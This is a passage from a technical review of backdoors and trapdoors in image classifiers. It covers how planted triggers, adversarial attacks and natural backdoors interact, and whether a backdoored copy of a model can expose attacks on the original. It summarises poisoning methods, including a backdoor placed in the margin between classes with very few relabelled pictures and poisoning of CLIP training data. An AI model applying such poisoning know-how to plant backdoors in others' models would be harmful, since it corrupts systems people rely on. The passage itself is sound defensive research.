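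In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of backdoor, each time putting the trigger on 10% of the training pictures. They then ran PGD on each picture and counted the steps until the network's label for it changed. Triggered pictures needed more steps than clean ones with all six backdoors, and the gap was larger with the stronger backdoors.

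Because typical step counts varied between backdoors and some triggered pictures changed label quickly, Yin and colleagues ranked the pictures by step count instead of setting a cut-off. They first corrected the counts to widen the gap, then set aside the top 20% of pictures. They reduced this share until a network retrained on the result kept its accuracy on clean pictures. On average across five of the backdoors, this caught 98.35% of triggered pictures and wrongly set aside 1.35% of clean ones. They had trained the networks on these same pictures, though, and a network may fit triggered pictures it has already seen more firmly than new ones.

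They also recorded which label the triggered pictures moved to. With every backdoor, at least 40% went back to their true label, whereas an even spread over the nine other classes would give 11%. A defender still couldn't tell a triggered picture from an ordinary adversarial input by disturbing a flagged picture until g drops the planted label and then checking whether g agrees with f. An ordinary adversarial input that has just crossed a boundary also tends to return to its true label after a small disturbance.

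### Where an attack stops

To see why their two-stage detector works, Jin and colleagues compared 500 each of clean, triggered and adversarial pictures on the same backdoored models. They made the adversarial pictures with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes a model mislabel a picture. They then produced 100 altered models by adding random noise to the parameters in each model's final layers, and counted how many changed each picture's label.

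For the most part, adversarial inputs changed label under light noise and only triggered pictures kept theirs under heavier noise, as the detector requires. But Jin and colleagues caught only 80% to 90% of triggered pictures using the heavier noise, because some of them also lay close to a boundary.

In this experiment, triggered pictures were the most stable of the three groups, and adversarial inputs computed for a backdoored model were the most fragile. The defender hopes that an attack will enter the trigger region and be detectable there, but these attacks did not behave like triggered pictures. If she looked for unusually stable pictures, she would find the ones with stickers on them and miss most of the attacks.

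This doesn't prove that the attacks missed the trigger region. In the two-dimensional example with τ = 0.2, if a full-sized sticker raises x₂ to 2, the triggered input (−1, 2) is about 1.50 inside g's border. The clean input (−1, 0) is 0.44 from the border on the other side, and the attack that took the trigger route stopped barely past it. The triggered input is therefore the most stable and the adversarial one the least, as Jin and colleagues found, even though the attack here did enter the trigger region. Attacks that make the smallest possible change produce fragile inputs wherever they cross the border. An attack that keeps pushing after it succeeds, as PGD often does, would end up deeper inside, and its output might look more like a triggered picture.

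Stability also depends on how strong the disturbance is. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) add random noise to a picture and measure how much the outputs of a network's neurons change. For one model, triggered by a white 5 × 5 pixel square, they compared 1,000 clean pictures with the same pictures carrying the square. Neuron outputs changed slightly less for the triggered pictures than for the clean ones under weak noise, but more when the noise was strong enough to make the pictures unrecognisable. Pu and colleagues attribute this to strong noise destroying the trigger, which they say accounts for most of the model's answer.

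The averages differed but the individual scores overlapped, so no single cut-off separated the two groups. Adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 also changed activations more than clean pictures did on average, but the highest clean score was above the lowest adversarial one. Pu and colleagues did much better when they stopped reducing each picture to one number. For adversarial inputs, they trained a small classifier on the changes in many neurons. Its AUROC was above 98% for most attacks, but nearer 90% for one that alters only a few pixels. For triggers, they sorted pictures into two clusters and reported an F1 score of at least 0.998 on eight combinations of backdoor and data set (F1 combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1).

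Those last figures deserve some caution. The preprint ends with a to-do list that includes showing the results in more detail. Clustering requires a collection of pictures of both kinds, whereas the two-model test judges one picture at a time. The trigger scores compare triggered pictures with clean ones, so they don't show whether the method could tell a triggered picture from an adversarial input that crossed an ordinary boundary.

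### The shape of the region

Measurements on single pictures reveal little about how far the trigger region extends. The two-dimensional maps in *Model X-ray* cover more of it. Each map shows the labels the model gives to a grid of 10,000 points on a plane that passes through three clean pictures and extends well beyond them. *Model X-ray* maps 20 planes for each model and calculates the share of the area that has the labels of the three clean pictures.

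As this share shrinks, the planted label spreads, and it could cover 80% to 90% of the area on average across a backdoored model's maps. The researchers suggest that the backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a fairly small move in many directions leads to the planted label. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, planting the backdoor with τ = 0.2 reduces the distance from the clean input to the nearest wrong answer from 1 to 0.44.

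The researchers tested whether the maps could identify backdoored models. For each of four combinations of data set and network, they trained 20 clean models and 140 backdoored ones, covering seven kinds of backdoor. When they used the area share to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, the average AUROC was 89.2% on CIFAR-10, 97.8% on German road signs, 98.0% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 94.4% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The lowest figure for any one kind of backdoor was 74.7%, on CIFAR-10.

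Two other backdoors did not fit the pattern. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, made the areas around clean pictures larger than in a clean model. Blended, which overlays a faint second picture, was not detected by a measure based on how concentrated the labels were. So a backdoor often changes the map, but the change depends on the trigger. The maps were also less distinctive when only a small share of the training pictures had the trigger. A defender who plants the backdoor herself can avoid that problem by adding the trigger to a larger share.

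The maps compare whole models, but the defender already knows that g contains a backdoor and needs to judge one flagged picture. She can't tell from a large area with the planted label whether that picture lies in it because of the backdoor, and many points on the extended planes look nothing like a photograph anyone would submit. The shrinking of the clean areas may also bring harmless pictures closer to a disagreement.

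### What the activations show

Checking a flagged picture's activations is useful only if g processes a panda with a yellow square differently from an actual teapot. Jin and colleagues tested this by measuring how densely the training pictures with the same label cluster around each picture in the model's last hidden layer. A picture in a sparse region doesn't resemble the normal members of its class.

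Triggered pictures were easy to tell from clean ones when the trigger was a small square. The AUROC was almost 100% on digits, 99.3% on road signs and 99.6% on faces, compared with 79.5% to 85.5% for adversarial inputs on the same models. But when the trigger was a watermark spread across the whole face, the AUROC for triggered pictures dropped to 70.9%, below the 78.0% for adversarial inputs. A defender who wants to recognise her own backdoor in the activations would do better with a compact trigger.

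Jin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and recorded how often the predicted label changed from one layer to the next. By this measure, however, they found triggered and adversarial pictures very hard to tell apart. For both, classifiers on the early layers still predicted the original label, and those on the later layers predicted the wrong one. A label that changes late in the network therefore does not show that a planted backdoor caused the change.

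### Reaching the planted label without the trigger

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that many patterns besides the original trigger, which they call alternative triggers, can set off the same backdoor. An alternative trigger can have almost nothing in common with the original at the pixel level. One of their original triggers was a white square of nine pixels in a corner, while an alternative trigger spreads faint changes over the whole picture and has to be computed separately for each picture.

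To find them, Abad and colleagues first run clean pictures through a backdoored network, and then the same pictures with the original trigger. They average the activations near the end of the network for each set and take the difference. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the "backdoor direction", d. As a check, they shifted the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along d. The average probability of the planted label rose from about 7% with no shift to 90% at six tenths of the shift that the original trigger produces, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

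They then search for a small change to a clean picture that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(x) = −ℓ(t, g(x)) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩.

Here ℓ again measures error, φ(x) denotes the activations, and β weights the second term. The first term pushes g towards the planted label, and the second pushes the activations in the same direction as the original trigger does. With changes of up to 32/255 in each colour value, the search succeeded on 63% to 100% of pictures, depending on the data set, the network and the backdoor.

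Abad and colleagues also applied two methods for repairing backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, the repairs cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%. Alternative triggers computed on the repaired models still succeeded on 63% to 87% of pictures. They conclude that the repairs had broken the link to the original pattern but left the backdoor in place.

If they are right, the trigger region is much larger than the set of pictures that contain the trigger. That would help a defender who wants attacks to end up there, but she could no longer recognise the region by looking for yellow squares, because a picture inside it could look exactly like an ordinary adversarial input aimed at class t.

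A simpler explanation for their results is that the alternative triggers are ordinary adversarial inputs and have little to do with the backdoor. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all activations that the last layer labels t. This includes activations from genuine pictures of class t and from any adversarial input that reaches class t across an ordinary boundary. A picture can therefore be in their backdoor region without being in the trigger region.

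Their comparison with a plain attack, PGD towards the planted label without the term for the backdoor direction, adds to the doubt. Against the white-square backdoor on CIFAR-10, the plain attack succeeded on 98.2% of pictures with changes of at most 8/255. At 32/255 it succeeded on 99.9%, compared with 99.8% for the guided search on the same network. On TinyImageNet, a larger data set, the plain attack did slightly better than the guided search against this backdoor, with 93.2% compared with 89.5%. The guided search moved activations further along d, but the plain attack succeeded without moving them as far.

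The direction d may not be specific to the backdoor either. It points from the activations of clean pictures to those of pictures that the network labels t, so part of it may represent evidence for class t, and the activations of genuine teapot pictures could lie in the same direction.

Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers had no effect on clean models, but they report no control test of an attack aimed at class t on those models. If the same search succeeded as often on g0 as on g, the planted backdoor would not be helping the attacker. The alternative triggers that survive in repaired models could be remnants of the backdoor or ordinary adversarial inputs, which a repair aimed at a backdoor wouldn't necessarily remove. Until somebody runs the control, a defender can't treat a shift along d as proof that a picture set off her backdoor.

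### A backdoor in the margin between classes

Even if the white square has a recognisable region, other backdoors may not. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, deliberately place one where the classifier is least certain. For two classes whose average activations are μ₁ and μ₂, they define an ambiguous band that contains all activations z with

| ⟨z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, μ₁ − μ₂⟩ | ≤ ε.

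A picture lies in the middle of this band when its activations are equally far from the two class averages, and ε sets the band's width. Few training pictures fall there, so a few false labels can move the boundary a long way without affecting the rest of the model much.

Feng and colleagues relabel pictures from the band as the attacker's class, t, and compute a faint trigger that pulls the pictures' activations towards the average of class t. They report that with false labels on 0.01% of the training data or less, the trigger worked at least 90% of the time and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The older methods they list needed between 0.05% and 10%. With five to ten relabelled pictures, the probability that inputs in the band received the attacker's label rose above 95%.

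Here the backdoor works by taking over the area around the boundary, which weakens the general claim that inputs near a trigger differ from inputs near an ordinary boundary. The trigger also pulls a picture's activations towards those of genuine members of class t, which would make the picture harder to recognise by its features. Cryptographers have designed undetectable backdoors, which weaken the claim further.

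The defender can choose a more conspicuous backdoor. Feng and colleagues designed theirs for attackers who want to stay hidden, while she wants hers to be noticeable, at least when she inspects a flagged picture. But she also wants attacks to reach it, and small adversarial changes tend to end near ordinary boundaries, so putting the backdoor there has some appeal.

Suppose the defender builds a band between "panda" and "teapot" in which the copy, g, always answers "teapot". If an attacker changes a panda just enough to make the original model, f, answer "teapot", the picture lands in the band. Both models then answer "teapot", and the test misses it. If the attacker instead changes a teapot just enough to make f answer "panda", g still answers "teapot", and the test flags the picture. The test also flags any natural picture of a panda that falls on f's "panda" side of the band. The defender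 would see the same pattern if retraining had only moved the boundary slightly towards the pandas.

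## Whether attacks land where the two models differ

Whether the two-model test catches an attack depends heavily on which model the attacker searched. If she searched the backdoored copy, g, the outcome depends on whether she ran into the planted backdoor, and if she searched the original, f, it depends on whether her picture transfers to g.

### How a trapdoor catches an attack

The best evidence on attackers who search a backdoored model comes from Shan and colleagues. In their trapdoor defence, a single model both answers users and contains the trapdoor. The attacker can see the model's design and all its parameters, but not the training data or the detector. In the basic experiments, she also doesn't know that the model has a trapdoor.

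The defender starts by choosing a label to protect, such as "teapot". She makes a trigger from random noise, in the simplest version a square of 6 × 6 pixels in the bottom right corner, and blends it into randomly chosen training pictures. Inside the square, each pixel value x becomes

x′ = (1 − κ) · x + κ · δ,

where δ is the noise and κ is 0.1. Nine tenths of each value still come from the picture, so the square is faint. She labels the altered pictures "teapot" and trains the model on them together with the clean ones. On German road signs, the model failed to learn the trapdoor when there were fewer than about three altered pictures for every hundred clean ones.

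She then runs many pictures with the trigger through the trained model and averages their neuron activations just before the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. If φ(x) stands for the activations that a picture x produces and Δ for the trigger, the trapdoor's signature is

S = average of φ(x + Δ).

When a new picture arrives, she measures how closely its activations match the signature, using cosine similarity:

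cos(φ(x), S) = ⟨φ(x), S⟩ / (‖φ(x)‖ · ‖S‖).

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The defender flags the picture if the similarity exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, she chooses an acceptable false-flag rate, say 5%, computes the similarity for a set of harmless pictures, and takes the value that only 5% of them exceed.

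The defender can also protect every label by planting a separate trapdoor for each one. Shan and colleagues built each trapdoor from five small squares scattered over the picture, and compared each incoming picture with the signature for the label the model gave it. Their face-recognition model had 1,283 trapdoors, and each still worked at least 97% of the time.

A high detection rate shows that attacks on the trapdoored model produce activations like the trapdoor's. It doesn't directly measure how often an original and a copy would disagree, because the method never compares two models.

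### What the theorem assumes

Shan and colleagues' first theorem assumes that adding a trapdoor's trigger to any picture the model doesn't already label t makes the model label it t with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is small. Suppose an attacker alters a picture so that it produces almost the same activations as the original picture with the trigger added, meaning that their cosine similarity is close to 1. According to the theorem, this attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

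A second theorem allows the defender and the attacker to use different kinds of pictures. Let ρ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two collections of pictures assign to any event. The attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ), again provided that its activations resemble the trapdoor's. For example, if the trapdoor fails on 3% of the defender's pictures (μ = 0.03) and ρ is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

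The theorems assume that an attack resembles the trapdoor and conclude that it will succeed, but the defender needs roughly the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor. The theorems' conclusion isn't surprising given their assumption, because the model's answer depends only on its final activations, and pictures with nearly the same activations will usually get the same label. An attack whose activations matched those of a photograph of a teapot would probably also succeed in getting the label "teapot".

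The argument for the resemblance is based on how attackers search. Each step of an attack such as PGD reduces the model's error for the label the attacker wants. Shan and colleagues suggest that planting a trapdoor creates a large new dip in this error near ordinary pictures, and that the search tends to end up there. The proof assumes that the direction towards the trigger dominates the search. In the two-dimensional example, that was true at one threshold and false at the other, so experiments are needed to find out whether a real attacker goes that way.

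### How often the attacks matched the signature

Shan and colleagues ran six attacks, each aimed at a label with a trapdoor. They used PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), and a variant of CW called Elastic Net. They also used FGSM, the one-step attack from the panda example; BPDA, a version of PGD for models that hide their gradients; and SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying small random changes. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected with the threshold set for 5% false flags. In each cell, the left number is for a trapdoor on one label and the right number is for trapdoors on all labels.

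| Data set | CW | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.0 / 96.8 | 96.7 / 98.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94.1 |
| German road signs | 96.3 / 95.6 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 98.1 | 100 / 97.6 | 93.8 / 97.2 | 100 / 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 / 94.0 | 97.0 / 94.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 96.4 / 97.3 |
| Faces | 97.5 / 98.7 | 98.8 / 98.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97.5 | 96.8 / 96.3 | 97.0 / 94.8 |

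With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of clean inputs, detection was still above 88% in every case. Planting trapdoors for all labels lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

The results for CW are encouraging because the attack makes such small changes. Jin and colleagues found that CW inputs for backdoored models were fragile and so didn't behave like triggered pictures. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the activations of CW inputs matched the trapdoor's signature at least 94% of the time. Shan and colleagues also raised CW's "confidence" setting, which makes the attack continue after the label has changed. This seems to move inputs further into the trapdoor, since detection stayed between 97% and 100%, while the detection rate of a rival method based on the geometry of activations dropped below 2%.

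It is less certain that the signature is specific to the trapdoor. Like Abad and colleagues' backdoor direction, it may partly represent teapots in general, in which case any attack aimed at "teapot" would match it to some degree. Shan and colleagues checked a model without a trapdoor and found that attacks were no more similar to the triggered pictures than clean pictures were. But the trigger doesn't lead to "teapot" in that model, so the trigger's signature there would contain no evidence for the class. A better test would compare the attacks with pictures of real teapots in the trapdoored model.

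The harmless pictures used to set the threshold matter for the same reason. The road-sign data has 43 classes, so an average class makes up about 2.3% of the pictures. If the harmless pictures come from all classes, a defender could flag every genuine member of the protected class and still flag less than 5% of harmless pictures overall.

### A second test on faces

Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, planted a trapdoor for each of 1,000 people in a face-recognition model, then attacked the model with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They used a stricter rule for the threshold, comparing each harmless picture with the signature for the label the model gave it. At a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of harmless pictures, they detected just over 78% of the adversarial inputs.

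That is clearly lower than the 94% to 100% in Shan and colleagues' experiments. The threshold may explain part of the gap, but Liu and Chen also used different attacks, a different model and a different kind of trigger, and they didn't test the effect of each difference separately. Their trapdoors were mainly meant to stop model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct the faces it learned from. The attacker searches for a realistic face that the model assigns to a given person, so Liu and Chen spread each trigger faintly over the whole picture and adjusted it until a second network could not easily distinguish triggered faces from clean ones.

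This also worked on inversion, where 78.68% of the faces reconstructed by the strongest attack tested matched a trapdoor's signature. Trapdoors like Shan and colleagues' were ineffective against inversion, which suggests that a trapdoor attracts a search only if it satisfies the search's limits. For example, a search for realistic faces won't end up at a square of noise, and a search that can change each pixel only slightly won't end up at a bright yellow sticker.

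### Looking for the trigger in the pixels

A defender could also look for the trigger in the picture itself rather than in the activations. In *HoneyModels*, Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) use a secret key to choose which pixels to alter and how. They apply this watermark to a share of the training pictures and give each one a random wrong label. They hope that an attacker who follows the model's gradients will unknowingly reproduce part of the watermark. To check a picture, they pass the selected pixels to a simple classifier trained on 1,500 adversarial inputs made with CW, PGD and JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels.

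The paper's abstract reports that the method can reveal 69.5% of attackers. In the results, however, 69.5% is the classifier's overall accuracy on digits, which also counts the clean pictures it correctly let through. It caught 54.0% of the attacks and flagged 14.1% of the clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, it caught 50.5% of the attacks and flagged 37.8% of the clean pictures, which is not much better than guessing.

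PGD was the easiest attack to detect on digits, where the classifier caught every PGD attack and flagged 4.9% of clean pictures. Abdou and colleagues explain that PGD changes the whole picture and so reproduces more of the watermark. CW changes the picture as little as possible, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier flagged 18.9% of CW attacks but 76.6% of clean pictures.

Attacks therefore seem to resemble a planted trigger much more closely in their activations than in their pixels. The comparison with Shan and colleagues is imperfect, though, because their trapdoor always leads to the same label, which gives an attacker who wants that label a consistent route to it. The watermark leads to many different wrong labels, such as "bear" on one picture and "gibbon" on another, so it gives her a much less consistent route to any one of them.

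### Whether attacks move in the backdoor's direction

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* gives a more detailed test, which covers several kinds of backdoor and measures each layer. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them. An extra set of activations collects information from all the patches and determines the label. The researchers used ready-made backdoored transformers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pictures had contained the trigger.

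They calculated the backdoor's direction much as Abad and colleagues did, but separately at each layer. To confirm that the models used this direction, they removed it from the parameters of 33 models. The trigger's average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

They then ran five steps of PGD on 3,200 clean pictures for each model, changing each colour value by up to 8/255. The attacks weren't aimed at any particular label. For each picture, they measured the cosine similarity between the attack's change to the activations and the backdoor's direction. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with the trigger on 10% of training pictures. In the similarity columns, the left number is the average for attacks that ended in the planted class, and the right number is the average for all other attacks.

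| Backdoor | Attacks ending in planted class | Similarity at layer 7 | Similarity at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP (slightly coarser colours) | 41.5% | 0.84 / 0.21 | 0.87 / 0.12 |
| BadNet (visible patch) | 7.6% | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.29 / −0.02 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 4.0% | 0.72 / −0.18 | 0.73 / −0.06 |
| TrojanNN (visible patch) | 0.7% | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.00 |
| Blended (second picture overlaid) | 0.2% | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.00 |
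| SSBA (faint pattern that varies by picture) | 0.1% | −0.08 / −0.20 | 0.16 / −0.06 |

If the attacks had spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes, about 1% would have ended in the planted class. BPP's share is far above that. BadNet's and WaNet's shares are also above 1%, but PGD attacks on those models ended in some other classes about as often. The researchers didn't run the same attack on transformers without a backdoor, so some of the preference for the planted class could have predated the backdoor.

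The middle layers are more informative than the last ones because, by layer 11, the activations largely reflect the final label. Any attack that ends in the planted class will therefore look somewhat like the trigger there. At layer 7, attacks that ended in the planted class already matched the backdoor's direction closely on the BPP and WaNet models, but not on the BadNet model. The researchers attribute this to how visible each trigger is, since an attack limited to very small changes can imitate a slight warping or coarsening of the picture but not a bright patch.

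A measurement at layer 7 might miss the patch if information about it reaches the label-determining activations late. The researchers' attacks on pictures that already had the trigger allow a check at layer 9, in the CIFAR-100 model with BadNet's patch on 5% of the training pictures. Those that restored the original label had an average similarity of −0.64 to the backdoor's direction, so the patch was clearly visible at that layer and the attacks had been undoing it. Attacks that started from clean pictures and ended in the planted class averaged only 0.05 at the same layer, so they had reached that class by a route other than the backdoor.

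On the other data sets, the share of attacks that ended in the planted class was unpredictable. On CIFAR-10, again with the trigger on 10% of the training pictures, it ranged from 16% to 38%, compared with 11% for an even spread. WaNet had the highest share, but its attacks had an average similarity of only 0.21 at layer 7, so many of them probably reached the class without using the backdoor. With SSBA on TinyImageNet, 69.5% of attacks ended in the planted class, and their similarity at layer 7 was 0.80. With the same kind of trigger on only 5% of the training pictures, the share was 3.8% and the similarity was 0.32.

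These results look much worse for the defender than Shan and colleagues', probably in large part because the attackers had different aims. Shan and colleagues' attackers wanted a label that had a trapdoor, while the attackers of the transformers accepted any wrong label, and most of them reached one that had no backdoor. A defender can deal with this by planting a trapdoor for every label, as Shan and colleagues did.

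The type of trigger also matters. Jin and colleagues' results favoured a compact trigger because it was easy to recognise in the activations. But the visible patches in the transformers were also compact, and the attacks made little use of them. Shan and colleagues' trigger was a compact, faint square that changed each pixel by at most about 25 steps out of 255. PGD could change each pixel by only 8 steps in their experiments, so it couldn't have reproduced the square exactly, but the activations from its images still matched the signature.

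### From the copy back to the original

The two-model test also requires an attack on g to leave f correct, or at least lead it to a different wrong label. Shan and colleagues tested whether attacks on models without a trapdoor worked on the trapdoored model, but not whether attacks on the trapdoored model worked on models without one.

Comparing the two models should work well when an attack depends on the backdoor, which f doesn't have. But the attacker's change may also contain ordinary evidence for "teapot", which could mislead f too. An attack that reached the planted class without using the backdoor, as many apparently did with WaNet on CIFAR-10, is even more likely to mislead f.

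An attacker who can only send pictures to g and read its answers may fare no better than one who can see inside it. In an experiment on road signs, Shan and colleagues let an attacker train a substitute model on a trapdoored model's answers and compute her attacks on the substitute. The substitute learned the trapdoor too, and the signature check detected more than 95% of her attacks at a 5% false-flag rate. This works only if g answers users, because a substitute trained on f's answers would learn from a model that has no trapdoor.

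### Why transfer decides the rest

When an attacker targets f, the test misses a successful attack if the other model gives the same wrong label. The share of successful attacks missed is therefore the rate at which they transfer with the same wrong label, and the defense fails if that rate is high.

In a simplified case, an attack moves a panda image in a straight line across f's border between "panda" and "gibbon" and continues for a distance o past it. On the same line, g's border lies a distance s beyond f's, with s negative if g's border comes first. The attack transfers and fools both models if o is at least s; otherwise, the test catches it.

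Suppose retraining has moved g's border at random, so that s is normally distributed across pictures with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test then catches half of the attacks that stop right at f's border, 16% of those that continue for a distance of 1 past it, and about 2% of those that continue for a distance of 2. An attacker can benefit from this without knowing about the test, as long as her attack keeps going after it has succeeded.

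The defender could make g differ more from f. Doubling the standard deviation of s would raise detection at a distance of 2 from 2% to 16%, but the wider gap between the two borders would also cause more false flags.

Shan and colleagues' tests of Xu and colleagues' detector are consistent with this, although that detector uses only one model. On CIFAR-10, it caught all CW attacks, which stop close to the border, but only 69% of PGD attacks and 33% of FGSM attacks.

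A picture can cross a real classifier's border in thousands of directions. The shortest path across f's border may run almost parallel to g's, in which case the attack won't transfer however far it goes. Transfer depends more on how much the two models share these directions than on small shifts in their borders.

### Measured transfer to a trapdoored model

Shan and colleagues worried that an attacker might get around the trapdoor by computing attacks on a model without one, so they tested whether such attacks transfer to the trapdoored model. In one experiment, the attacker had the clean model, trained without any trapdoor. In the other, she knew the exact trigger and used it to make the trapdoored model unlearn the trapdoor, which reduced the trigger's success rate from 99% to about 2%.

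An attack counted as transferring only if the trapdoored model gave the label the attacker wanted. The two-model test can't detect this kind of transfer. The averages below are over the six attacks, with the highest rate for any one attack in brackets.

| Data set | From the clean model | From the cleaned model |
|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 1.1% (3.0%) | 2.0% (4.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1% (2.8%) | 3.5% (6.7%) |
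| Faces | 0.6% (2.1%) | 1.2% (4.1%) |

If f were the clean model and g the trapdoored one, the two-model test would have caught about 97% or more of the successful attacks in each of these experiments, without using a signature. The signature check would have been nearly useless here, since it detected only 7.42% of the attacks computed on the cleaned road-sign model.

The trapdoored models must have differed from the clean ones by more than a small random shift in their decision boundaries, because at least half of the attacks would have transferred after such a shift. Shan and colleagues say the low transfer surprised them. They suggest that a trapdoored model changes enough to stop attacks from transferring because it has to learn the distribution of triggered images as well as clean ones.

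But their experiments don't show that the trapdoor was responsible. They appear to have trained the trapdoored models from scratch rather than retraining finished ones, and two separately trained models can have different weaknesses even if neither contains a trapdoor. They report no transfer rate between two clean models for comparison. They also tried attacks computed on the trapdoored model after pruning some of its neurons, and fewer than 5% of these transferred. The pruning had reduced clean accuracy by more than 32 percentage points, so crude damage to a model can reduce transfer just as much.

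The cleaned model is closer to the defender's situation because it started from the trapdoored model's parameters. The two are related in the same way as f and g, except that the trapdoored model came first. On average, transfer from the cleaned model was two to three times as high as from the clean model, as one would expect from shared parameters, but it was still very low. This is the most favourable result for the two-model test against attackers who work on the original.

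Feldsar and colleagues found contrary evidence on CIFAR-10, where most attacks in one PGD setting transferred to their surrogates with the same wrong label. Those surrogates shared all but the last layer with the protected network. Retraining a copy can change every layer, but a defender who retrains gently to limit false flags may still leave most layers almost unchanged.

Even if attacks on f rarely transfer to g, the backdoor may not be the cause, because the control copy, g0, might resist the same attacks. A defender can test this on her own models by computing attacks on f at several strengths and counting how often g and g0 each return the same wrong label as f. If the two counts are about equal, planting the trigger has added no protection against this attacker.

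## Harmless but unusual images that set off the test

The two-model test also needs natural images to stay out of the places where f and g differ. When a natural image lands there, the test raises a false flag, which can happen for three reasons:

- **The image has a natural feature that resembles the trigger.** A zoo visitor photographs a panda beside a square yellow sign, and g outputs "teapot".
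- **The image is unlike anything in the training data.** Somebody uploads a chest X-ray to a classifier of animals and household objects. Training did little to settle either model's answer to such a picture, so the two answers can easily differ.
- **The image is ambiguous.** A handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9. The original model outputs 4, but retraining has shifted the copy's border slightly, and the copy outputs 9.

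### Objects that look like the trigger

A harmless object doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off a backdoor. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) trained 50 face-recognition networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger, such as a hat or a pair of sunglasses. They collected another 50 similar but not identical accessories, including a different model of red sunglasses, and searched them for one that would set off each network's backdoor. In 92% of the networks, the accessory they found caused more than 80% of faces to receive the planted label. An accessory of the original kind and colour was among the five best candidates for only 74% of the networks, so a noticeably different object also worked in some of them.

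If one of these networks were g, a visitor's own red sunglasses might cause a false flag. The risk is probably lower than the 92% figure implies, because Raj and colleagues placed and scaled each accessory to match a trigger pattern they had reconstructed from the network.

A defender could use a combination of objects instead of a single object, since few people wear a red hat with a blue bow tie. Raj and colleagues trained ten networks of this kind. The combinations they found still made the networks assign the planted label to 88.6% of faces on average, although the original combination was among the top five for only two networks. The planted combination may be rare, but the backdoor may also respond to many similar ones.

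### Triggers that nobody planted

Classifiers can also learn triggers by accident, which researchers call natural backdoors. Raj and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored networks, and declared a network backdoored if at least one accessory made it give more than 80% of faces the same label. The false-positive rate was 0.5, which would mean that five of the ten clean networks were flagged as backdoored. The researchers take this as a sign that the clean networks had unintended backdoors. Ten networks is a small sample, and the published rates may be based on a different count, since the reported detection rate of 0.94 isn't possible with ten networks.

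Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, found a natural backdoor in classifiers of handwritten digits. Their method starts with a random patch and changes it repeatedly to find one that makes a model give most pictures the same label. It correctly identified the planted label in backdoored digit models 94.4% of the time, and every mistake named the digit 8. A patch can easily make another digit look like an 8, especially when it may cover 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 picture. In clean models, the patches it found were concentrated in the middle of the picture, where they could redraw the digit. Clean models trained on other data sets also had a label that patches could produce unusually easily.

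Repetition in the training data can also produce a natural backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match pictures with captions. In CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, they found 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. These made up about 0.03% of the collection, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP by tampering with only 0.01% of its training data.

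Huang and colleagues then searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture with this caption. On ImageNet test pictures, the pattern worked 92.38% of the time for their own model and 98.92% of the time for a publicly available one. They computed the pattern to have this effect, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary photograph of a birthday cake would have it.

The largest investigation comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which several teams built detectors to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) identified the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds. The researchers suspected that natural vulnerabilities had misled the detectors. In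 some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone more adversarial training (training on attacked inputs to make a model more robust), but no pattern held in every round.

To look for the vulnerabilities directly, the researchers computed patches that would mislead the road-sign models from round 11. The smallest patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the triggers planted in that round. Except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, none of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Patches of the same size that showed random noise or unfamiliar signs almost always worked less than 10% of the time, though black patches occasionally did better. An arbitrary sticker is therefore unlikely to act like a trigger in a clean model.

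Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities don't seem to have distorted the programme's results. But only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was misjudged by half of the teams, so there were few widely shared errors for natural vulnerabilities to explain.

### What natural backdoors mean for two models

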